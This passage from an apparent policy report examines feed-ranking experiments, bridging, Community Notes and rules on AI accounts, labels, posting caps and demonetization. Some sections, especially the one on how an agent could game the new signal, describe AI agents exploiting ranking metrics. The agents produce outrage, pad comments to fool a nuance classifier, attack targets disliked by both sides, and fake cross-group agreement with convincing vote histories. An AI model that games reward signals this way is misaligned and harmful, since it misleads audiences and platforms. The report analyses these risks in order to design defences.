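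Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this drawback. A platform could also choose from far more than twenty tweets, and the larger pool might include more civil posts from opponents. Nobody used the new feed, though, so Milli and colleagues could measure its contents but not how readers or creators would respond. They also point out that Twitter's ranking may already have led people to write angrier tweets. In that case, the chronological set is angrier too, and the comparison understates the ranking's influence.

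A less drastic option is to change how much each reaction counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values X's ranking favored tended to conflict with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts went to posts that fit people's values, but replies showed almost no such pattern.

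Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would have made up two thirds of the total score if all the other reactions had been likes. Cutting the weight would reduce the reward for starting arguments, a reward that Facebook's 2018 formula increased. But the evidence about replies is thin, because the researchers analyzed only 961 reactions, of which about 65 would have been replies.

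### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a feed ranking on people using X. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of opponents, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

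The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with normal feeds, the experiment moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added extra ones to others'. Each group had its own control group. Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91 percent and made people feel 2.1 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while adding posts made people feel 2.5 points colder. The anger people reported while scrolling fell by about 5 points when posts were moved down and rose by about 5 when they were added, but surveys after the experiment showed no clear effect on emotions.

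Neither change significantly affected how many posts or replies the participants wrote, but these counts don't measure tone. The creators of the demoted posts kept almost all of their audience because the experiment reached so few of X's users.

It is uncertain whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their engagement with the platform. People shown fewer of these posts spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* and ScienceBlog both report that these participants spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

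In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than moderate ones. This complicates the claim that hostility increases engagement. An agent learning from these users might therefore produce more political content without becoming more hostile, much as the Kenyan writers did when their pay depended on clicks.

### Seeing less hate and sharing it

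*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the paper. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts. Another 6 million users formed the control group. The analysis covers about 232,000 active users who read Hindi and focuses on toxic posts about India's Muslim minority.

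In one month, users with random feeds viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts than the control group, which viewed an average of 19. About half of that drop came from viewing fewer posts overall, and the rest came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of those viewed. Time on the platform fell by 35 percent, so few companies would adopt random feeds voluntarily. Some of the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps.

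The number of toxic posts shared fell by only 20 percent, because users became more likely to share each toxic post they saw. Kalra estimates that this likelihood rose by 18 percent. Dividing the totals gives a smaller increase, about 10 percent (0.80 ÷ 0.73), probably because the two calculations weight users differently.

People who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment viewed 49 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 34 percent fewer. Those who had seen the least viewed about three more toxic posts a month but did not share more. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are fairly fixed and that they seek out what they like. Habit could also contribute, since someone who forwards two posts every morning will share a larger fraction of a shorter feed.

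TipTop's creators had almost no reason to change, since the experiment affected 1 percent of users. If the platform had given everyone a random feed, a toxic post would have lost the extra reach that personalization gave it, but viewers would still have been eager to share it. An operator who counted shares would see a smaller drop in the reward for toxic posts than one who counted views.

A two-month experiment on Bluesky, a network similar to X, also changed what people saw more than what they did. Northwestern University (2026) reports that more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, and had modest effects on users' own engagement.

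### Bridging

Bridging favors posts that are approved of by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose Mara's audience consists of 60 home cooks and 40 restaurant workers, and the two groups tend to disagree about food-safety rules.

| Post | Home cooks who approve | Restaurant workers who approve | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Restaurants are poisoning you" | 48 (80%) | 2 (5%) | 50 | 5% |
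| "How to spot a clean kitchen" | 24 (40%) | 14 (35%) | 38 | 35% |
| "Food inspectors are all corrupt" | 42 (70%) | 24 (60%) | 66 | 60% |

Ranking by total likes puts the attack on restaurants above the advice about clean kitchens. Ranking by the lower of the two approval rates reverses their order. But the attack on inspectors ranks first under both rules, because both groups enjoy it and the inspectors have no vote. An agent rewarded for bridging could learn to find targets that both groups dislike.

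X uses bridging to choose which Community Notes to display. Its basic model explains each rating of a note as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to say which side they are on. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the approval and the helpfulness score stays low.

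Thomas Renault, David Restrepo Amariles and Aurore Troussel estimated in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024) that displaying a note on a post cut its retweets by almost half and made its author 80 percent more likely to delete it. This shows that people respond to notes on their posts, but not that they write more accurate posts afterwards. X also uses bridging here to select notes, which is a narrower task than ranking a whole feed.

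*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | Not significant |
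| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 standard deviations |

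The polarization measure combines feelings toward each party with comfort about having friends in it. Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 51 percent of the time. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

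Only Diverse Approval matches the idea of bridging in the cooking example, and even that ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would approve of. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names scored posts on their wording. The trial is therefore weak evidence about ranking by actual agreement between opponents.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would adapt. They collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, but leave the analysis of their toxicity to a companion study. That analysis could show whether calmer feeds make people write more calmly, but not how people respond to a new reward, because nearly all their readers still had the platform's normal ranking.

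### Changing the counts and buttons

Since 2021, Instagram has let people hide like counts from others while still seeing the likes on their own posts. YouTube hid dislike counts from viewers that year but kept them visible to creators. Hiding counts may weaken imitation, since creators can no longer see what works for their rivals. But creators still get the reward of seeing their own counts, and an agent with access to its owner's dashboard would keep learning from them.

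Downvotes can penalize creators, but the records from Parler and Gab do not show that they reliably discourage hate. If an operator scores an agent by adding up all reactions, a downvote would even raise its score.

Other buttons can reward accuracy more directly. Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot ran six experiments with 951 people for *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (2023). Participants who received "trust" and "distrust" reactions shared more true posts relative to false ones than participants who received likes and dislikes. This is evidence that people respond to a better signal, but the participants were choosing which existing posts to share rather than writing their own.

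Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, put a quality rating beside the like count. A language model rated comments from 0 to 10 for qualities such as empathy and constructiveness. Participants chose between comments while seeing popularity scores, quality scores, both or neither. When they saw both scores, they picked the higher-quality comment 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent when they saw only popularity scores.

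People who write comments might also try to raise a visible quality score, as Wu and Zhao hope, but the participants in their study did not write comments. The strongest evidence that creators adapt to a better reward still comes from the German newspapers on Facebook, which changed their coverage but not necessarily their tone.

### How an agent could game the new signal

A visible quality score would let an agent's owner use best-of-*n* selection, generating several drafts and publishing the one that scores highest. Any flaw in the score would then shape what the agent publishes. Before their experiment, Stray and colleagues dropped a plan to favor "nuance" because their classifier mostly picked out long comments. An agent rewarded by that classifier would have learned to write long comments, whether or not they were nuanced.

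Delayed surveys are harder to exploit because they produce little data. Suppose a platform asks one viewer in a thousand, a week later, whether a post was worth their time, and 70 percent say yes for one style and 75 percent for another. A reliable comparison would take about 1,340 answers per style, by the sample-size formula used earlier, or 1.3 million views per style. Mara, with 3,000 views per weekly video, would need more than eight years for each style even if everyone asked answered. An operator with a hundred accounts that each post daily to audiences of that size would need nine days to test both styles, plus a week's wait for the last answers.

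A platform may lose this advantage if it uses the answers to train a ranking model. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Once the predictions affect reach, an agent can learn from its view counts within hours how to get high scores from the prediction model, which may have flaws that a survey of real viewers would reveal. The platform could keep some survey answers out of training and use them to check whether posts with high predicted scores still satisfy people.

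Hiding the ranking weights also slows learning, but anyone who can run enough tests can infer them from reach. Secrecy therefore hinders Mara more than an operator with a hundred accounts. It also makes creators waste effort, as *Clickbait vs. Quality* warns. Changing the weights often would make an agent's old results less useful, but human creators would have to start over too.

Agreement across groups can be harder to fake because one group cannot produce it alone. In the cooking example, someone who wanted the attack on restaurants to match the advice about clean kitchens would need 19 fake restaurant workers to approve it, bringing approval among restaurant workers to 21 of 59, or 36 percent. If the platform infers groups from past votes, those accounts would first need a history of voting like restaurant workers. Simple accounts that like everything would not qualify, but AI agents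 could easily maintain a convincing history.

### Trying rankings on simulated users

Platforms could test many rankings on users simulated by language models before trying a few on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* with 13,835 simulated users of X, all run by GPT-4o mini. At each of 20 steps, a simulated user read 40 real posts and chose which to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow.

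Placing two news posts at random in the feed raised news engagement from 1.1 to 7.6 percent of the users' actions. Moving those two posts to the first and third positions raised it to 40.8 percent. Real readers also favor the top of a feed, but two posts out of 40 seem unlikely to attract two fifths of their reactions. The model read the whole feed in a single prompt, so the result may partly reflect how it handles long text.

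The researchers compared the simulated effect of adding news with the effect found in a study of people. The two were similar in direction and, after adjusting for the amount of news added, in size. They made no such comparison for moving news to the top, the intervention that did best. They recommend using simulations to narrow down ideas before testing them on people.

Simulation may be more reliable for finding loopholes in a ranking score. A platform could train an agent to maximize a proposed score and then have people read its posts. If the agent wrote long, empty comments or attacked a target that both sides dislike, the platform would have found a flaw in the score without needing to know whether simulated readers behave like real ones.

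## Limits on automated accounts, posting volume and payment

A new ranking formula applies equally to Mara and to an operator with a hundred AI accounts. Other rules target advantages that only the operator has: many accounts, drafts that cost almost nothing, and enough posts to test one style against another. These rules interrupt different steps between one post and the next.

| Rule | Step it interrupts | Who applies it now | Evidence |
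|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on bots and AI content | Audience reaction | EU and China by law, some platforms | Small drop in likes in some studies, none in others |
| Identity checks on account owners | Running many accounts | Mostly a proposal | No trials |
| Caps on posts per person | Volume and testing | arXiv, for research papers | Total submissions kept rising |
| No pay for mass-produced or automated posts | Owner's income | YouTube, X | Reports of enforcement, no controlled comparison |
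| No recommendations for AI tracks | Reach | Deezer | Few streams, but perhaps for other reasons |
| Delayed or vague counts, limits on automated testing | Learning from results | Proposal | No trials |
| Duties on companies that train on reactions | Training | Voluntary steps by OpenAI and Meta | No trials |

### Making agents identify themselves

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI agent. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) list bots on social networks as an example. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Developers who can't predict where an agent will meet people must instruct it to disclose itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. Open-source developers have the same duty, but an owner who runs an open-source agent at home can delete the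 instruction.

A narrower duty covers published text. Suppose Mara, who earns a regular income from her channel, has her agent write posts. She doesn't have to label a recipe, but she does have to label a post informing the public about the food-safety scandal, unless someone with relevant knowledge has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A quick glance before publishing doesn't count as a check. If the agent answers viewers' comments, it has to disclose that it is an AI, whatever the subject. People who post for purely personal reasons have no labeling duty.

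The output of generative AI systems must also carry machine-readable marks, such as watermarks or metadata. According to the law firm Cobalt, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voluntary code of practice calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses the limit is the lower of the two. A one-person company with €200,000 in annual turnover would therefore risk at most €6,000, which an owner of profitable channels might accept as a cost of doing business.

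Platforms that only host AI content have no duty to label it under the AI Act, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels. China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check each file's metadata and label the content accordingly. Platforms must label content as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated content if the platform finds only traces of AI.

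Both laws took effect for everyone at once, so it is hard to measure how they changed what people post. A drop in likes would favor calmer posts only if labels reduced likes more on emotional posts than on calm ones.

Labels could help more if platforms used them to decide whose reactions to count. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* argues that the law probably also requires labels on agents' actions, since people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for human opinion. If 300 of a post's 500 likes came from labeled agents, a platform could rank the post on the other 200, so an operator's accounts could no longer promote each other. GovAI concedes that labels may fail if people ignore them or if most online content becomes AI-generated.

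### Finding accounts that hide

Some operators will leave the labels off, so platforms also need to detect AI accounts. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them automated, and its detector catches 90 percent of the automated accounts but wrongly flags 2 percent of the human ones. It will flag 4,500 automated accounts and 1,900 human ones, so about 30 percent of the flagged accounts will be human. If half of the accounts were automated, the same detector would flag 45,000 automated accounts and 1,000 human ones, and the human share would be about 2 percent. Automatic penalties are therefore much safer on a service like Deezer, where AI makes around half of the uploads, than on one where most accounts are human.

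Prolific writers face a greater risk of false accusation. If a detector checks each post separately, with the same 2 percent false alarm rate and independent errors, someone who writes 100 posts has an 87 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

Detection also misses many bots. Reddit's bans shrank Srinivasan's experiment but did not stop it.

Identity checks could limit how many accounts one person runs. On Moltbook, each human account operated 88 agents on average, if the site's own count was right. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, in which people store official credentials, could also hold proof of an agent's identity and permissions. A platform could then apply a limit to the owner rather than to each account.

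Identity checks reduce privacy. Dissidents, abuse victims and people who criticize their employers have good reasons not to give a platform their names. A credential could confirm that someone has no other account without revealing who they are, but an issuer would still have to verify each person, and people without documents could be unable to get one.

An operator can also rent accounts from real people. At a hypothetical $5 a month each, a hundred accounts would cost $500. Covering that would take about 59 million paid impressions a month at the $8.50 per million that Nigerian creators earned on X. Identity checks would therefore deter someone who posts for small payments much more than a political campaign with a budget.

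### Two papers a month

arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a volume cap on 1 October 2026. Each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out new norms for authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

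Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. The cap didn't bring the total down, and it is hard to see even a slowdown. Growth at the previous two years' average of nearly 3 percent a month would have produced about 41,500 submissions.

The cap may still have reduced the number of papers from the most prolific submitters. It affects only people who would otherwise have sent three or more. Suppose that 31,000 people send one paper each, 3,000 send two and 500 send six, which makes 40,000 papers. A perfectly enforced cap would remove 2,000 of them, or 5 percent, and ordinary growth would replace those within two months. Moderators could still be much better off if the 2,000 papers had taken up a lot of their time. October may also be busier than September in most years, in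 which case submissions might have risen further without the cap.

arXiv could find out by checking how many papers its heaviest submitters sent before and after the change, and whether moderators now reject a smaller share. Some authors may be taking turns submitting. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to the submitter rather than to all the authors, and expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Ten people running a paper mill could still send 20 papers a month.

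Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators have. Someone who uses AI agents to run analyses overnight might legitimately produce more than two papers a month, and even rejected submissions count toward the limit. The cap is hardest on people who work alone, because they have no co-author to submit for them.

A similar cap on a social network would slow down testing. Reliably comparing a distorted style with a plain one takes about 925 posts in each, by the earlier estimate. An operator with a hundred accounts that each post 20 times a day could finish the test in a day. With a cap of two posts a day per account, the test would take about nine days, and with the same cap per owner, about two and a half years. Either cap would also block useful automation, such as an earthquake alert account that needs to post 50 times in one night, unless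 the platform made exceptions.

A cap on posts also doesn't limit drafts. Suppose an operator used to publish ten drafts a day and may now publish only one. He will probably choose the one his reward model scores highest. If outrage has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, as in the earlier table, the average published post becomes angrier by 0.31 standard deviations, although readers see only a tenth as many posts. This selection suits arXiv, which wants authors to send their best work, but on a social network the "best" post may just be the one most likely to get a reaction.

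### Withholding pay and reach

YouTube denies payment to channels that mass-produce videos. Before a change in July 2026, this policy covered videos that seemed to follow a template with little variation or that were easy to replicate at scale. A violation could cost an entire channel its income. Tubefilter (2026) describes the July change as a clearer wording of the existing policy that lists three categories of videos that lose payment. The change does not restrict all AI-generated material, according to *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026).

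The policy also covers emotionally manipulative videos, which makes it unusually relevant to sensationalism. In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, YouTube's head of trust and safety says viewers find such videos off-putting and may not return to the channel or even the platform. Creators mainly risk losing income, so the videos may stay up and keep attracting viewers, and someone who posts for political influence would lose little.

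YouTube has also acted against entire channels. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* reports that it removed or emptied 16 of the most prominent AI channels, which had about 35 million subscribers in total. This began in late 2025 and sped up in January 2026. At the end of that month, Tubefilter's global top 50 still included several channels with low-quality AI videos. These reports don't show whether the owners of the removed channels quit, changed their videos or opened new channels.

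Mara would lose years of work if she lost her channel, but an operator of AI channels may lose only one of many copies. Suppose an AI channel costs $20 a month to run, takes two months to qualify for payment and then earns $300 a month. If YouTube cuts off its income after one paid month, the operator has still made a $240 profit. A higher threshold makes starting over more expensive, so YouTube's upcoming requirement of 10 million views for short videos may deter channel farms more than the content rules do, though it will also exclude many small human creators.

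X's Original Content Rewards Program excludes automated posts, but a person may be able to get around this by posting an agent's text by hand. In July 2025, Meta announced that Facebook accounts repeatedly reusing other people's material would lose payments for a time and get less distribution for everything they post. That rule discourages copying, but it doesn't stop an agent from posting original insults.

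Deezer limits the reach of AI tracks by leaving them out of its recommendations. Outsiders can't tell how many streams these tracks would otherwise get, but Deezer could measure this by recommending a random one in a hundred. The rule makes flooding the service less rewarding, but it treats a careful AI composer the same as a spammer, and neither can regain recommendations by making better music.

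### Giving agents less to learn from

Platforms could show creators their results later or less precisely. Both ideas are proposals without trials on how creators' tone responds.

Delaying the counts would mostly hinder an agent that imitates its own successes. If each batch of posts builds on the most successful post from the last batch, ten rounds take ten days when counts arrive within a day, but ten weeks when they arrive after a week. An operator who tests many styles at once waits only one extra week. Mara would also have to wait a week to learn that viewers had stopped watching because of a fault in the sound.

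Making counts less precise does little to slow this testing. If a platform showed only whether each post did better or worse than the typical post, the test would take about 1,460 posts per style instead of 925, under the same assumptions. An operator with a hundred accounts that post daily would need 29 days instead of 19. Notifying creators only when a post reaches the top 1 percent would raise the requirement to around 10,000 posts per style, or about 200 days for that operator, but most creators would not know whether anyone had seen their work.

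A platform could also keep automated accounts from using its testing tools or reading their own statistics through software. An account's owner could still copy the numbers by hand, or compare titles by posting them from different accounts. The owner could also train a click model on old data, like the Upworthy tests that Jung and An used, and choose among drafts without any new feedback. Such a model might become less accurate as tastes change.

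Regulators could instead place duties on companies that train models on people's reactions, such as testing whether the training made a model more dishonest, flattering or angry and publishing the results before release. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests and Meta's limit on reward scores are voluntary steps in this direction. Article 50 requires disclosure but doesn't restrict what a company may train a model to maximize. Regulators could enforce a new duty against Meta and OpenAI, but would struggle to enforce it against someone who trains a small click model at home.

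### What platforms stand to lose

Platforms would have to enforce most of these limits themselves, and some of the accounts they would restrict bring in viewers. Facebook declined to extend one of its fixes for divisive content if that would reduce engagement. YouTube also has a stake in AI videos because it is adding generative AI to its service, as Tubefilter notes.

Advertisers, however, can pressure platforms to act against AI channels. Tubefilter reports that low-quality AI channels faced little enforcement on YouTube until 2025, when advertisers threatened to withdraw money unless the platform cleaned up. Advertisers want to pay for human attention, so platforms have a strong reason to remove fake viewers but much less reason to remove an AI channel that real people enjoy being angry at.
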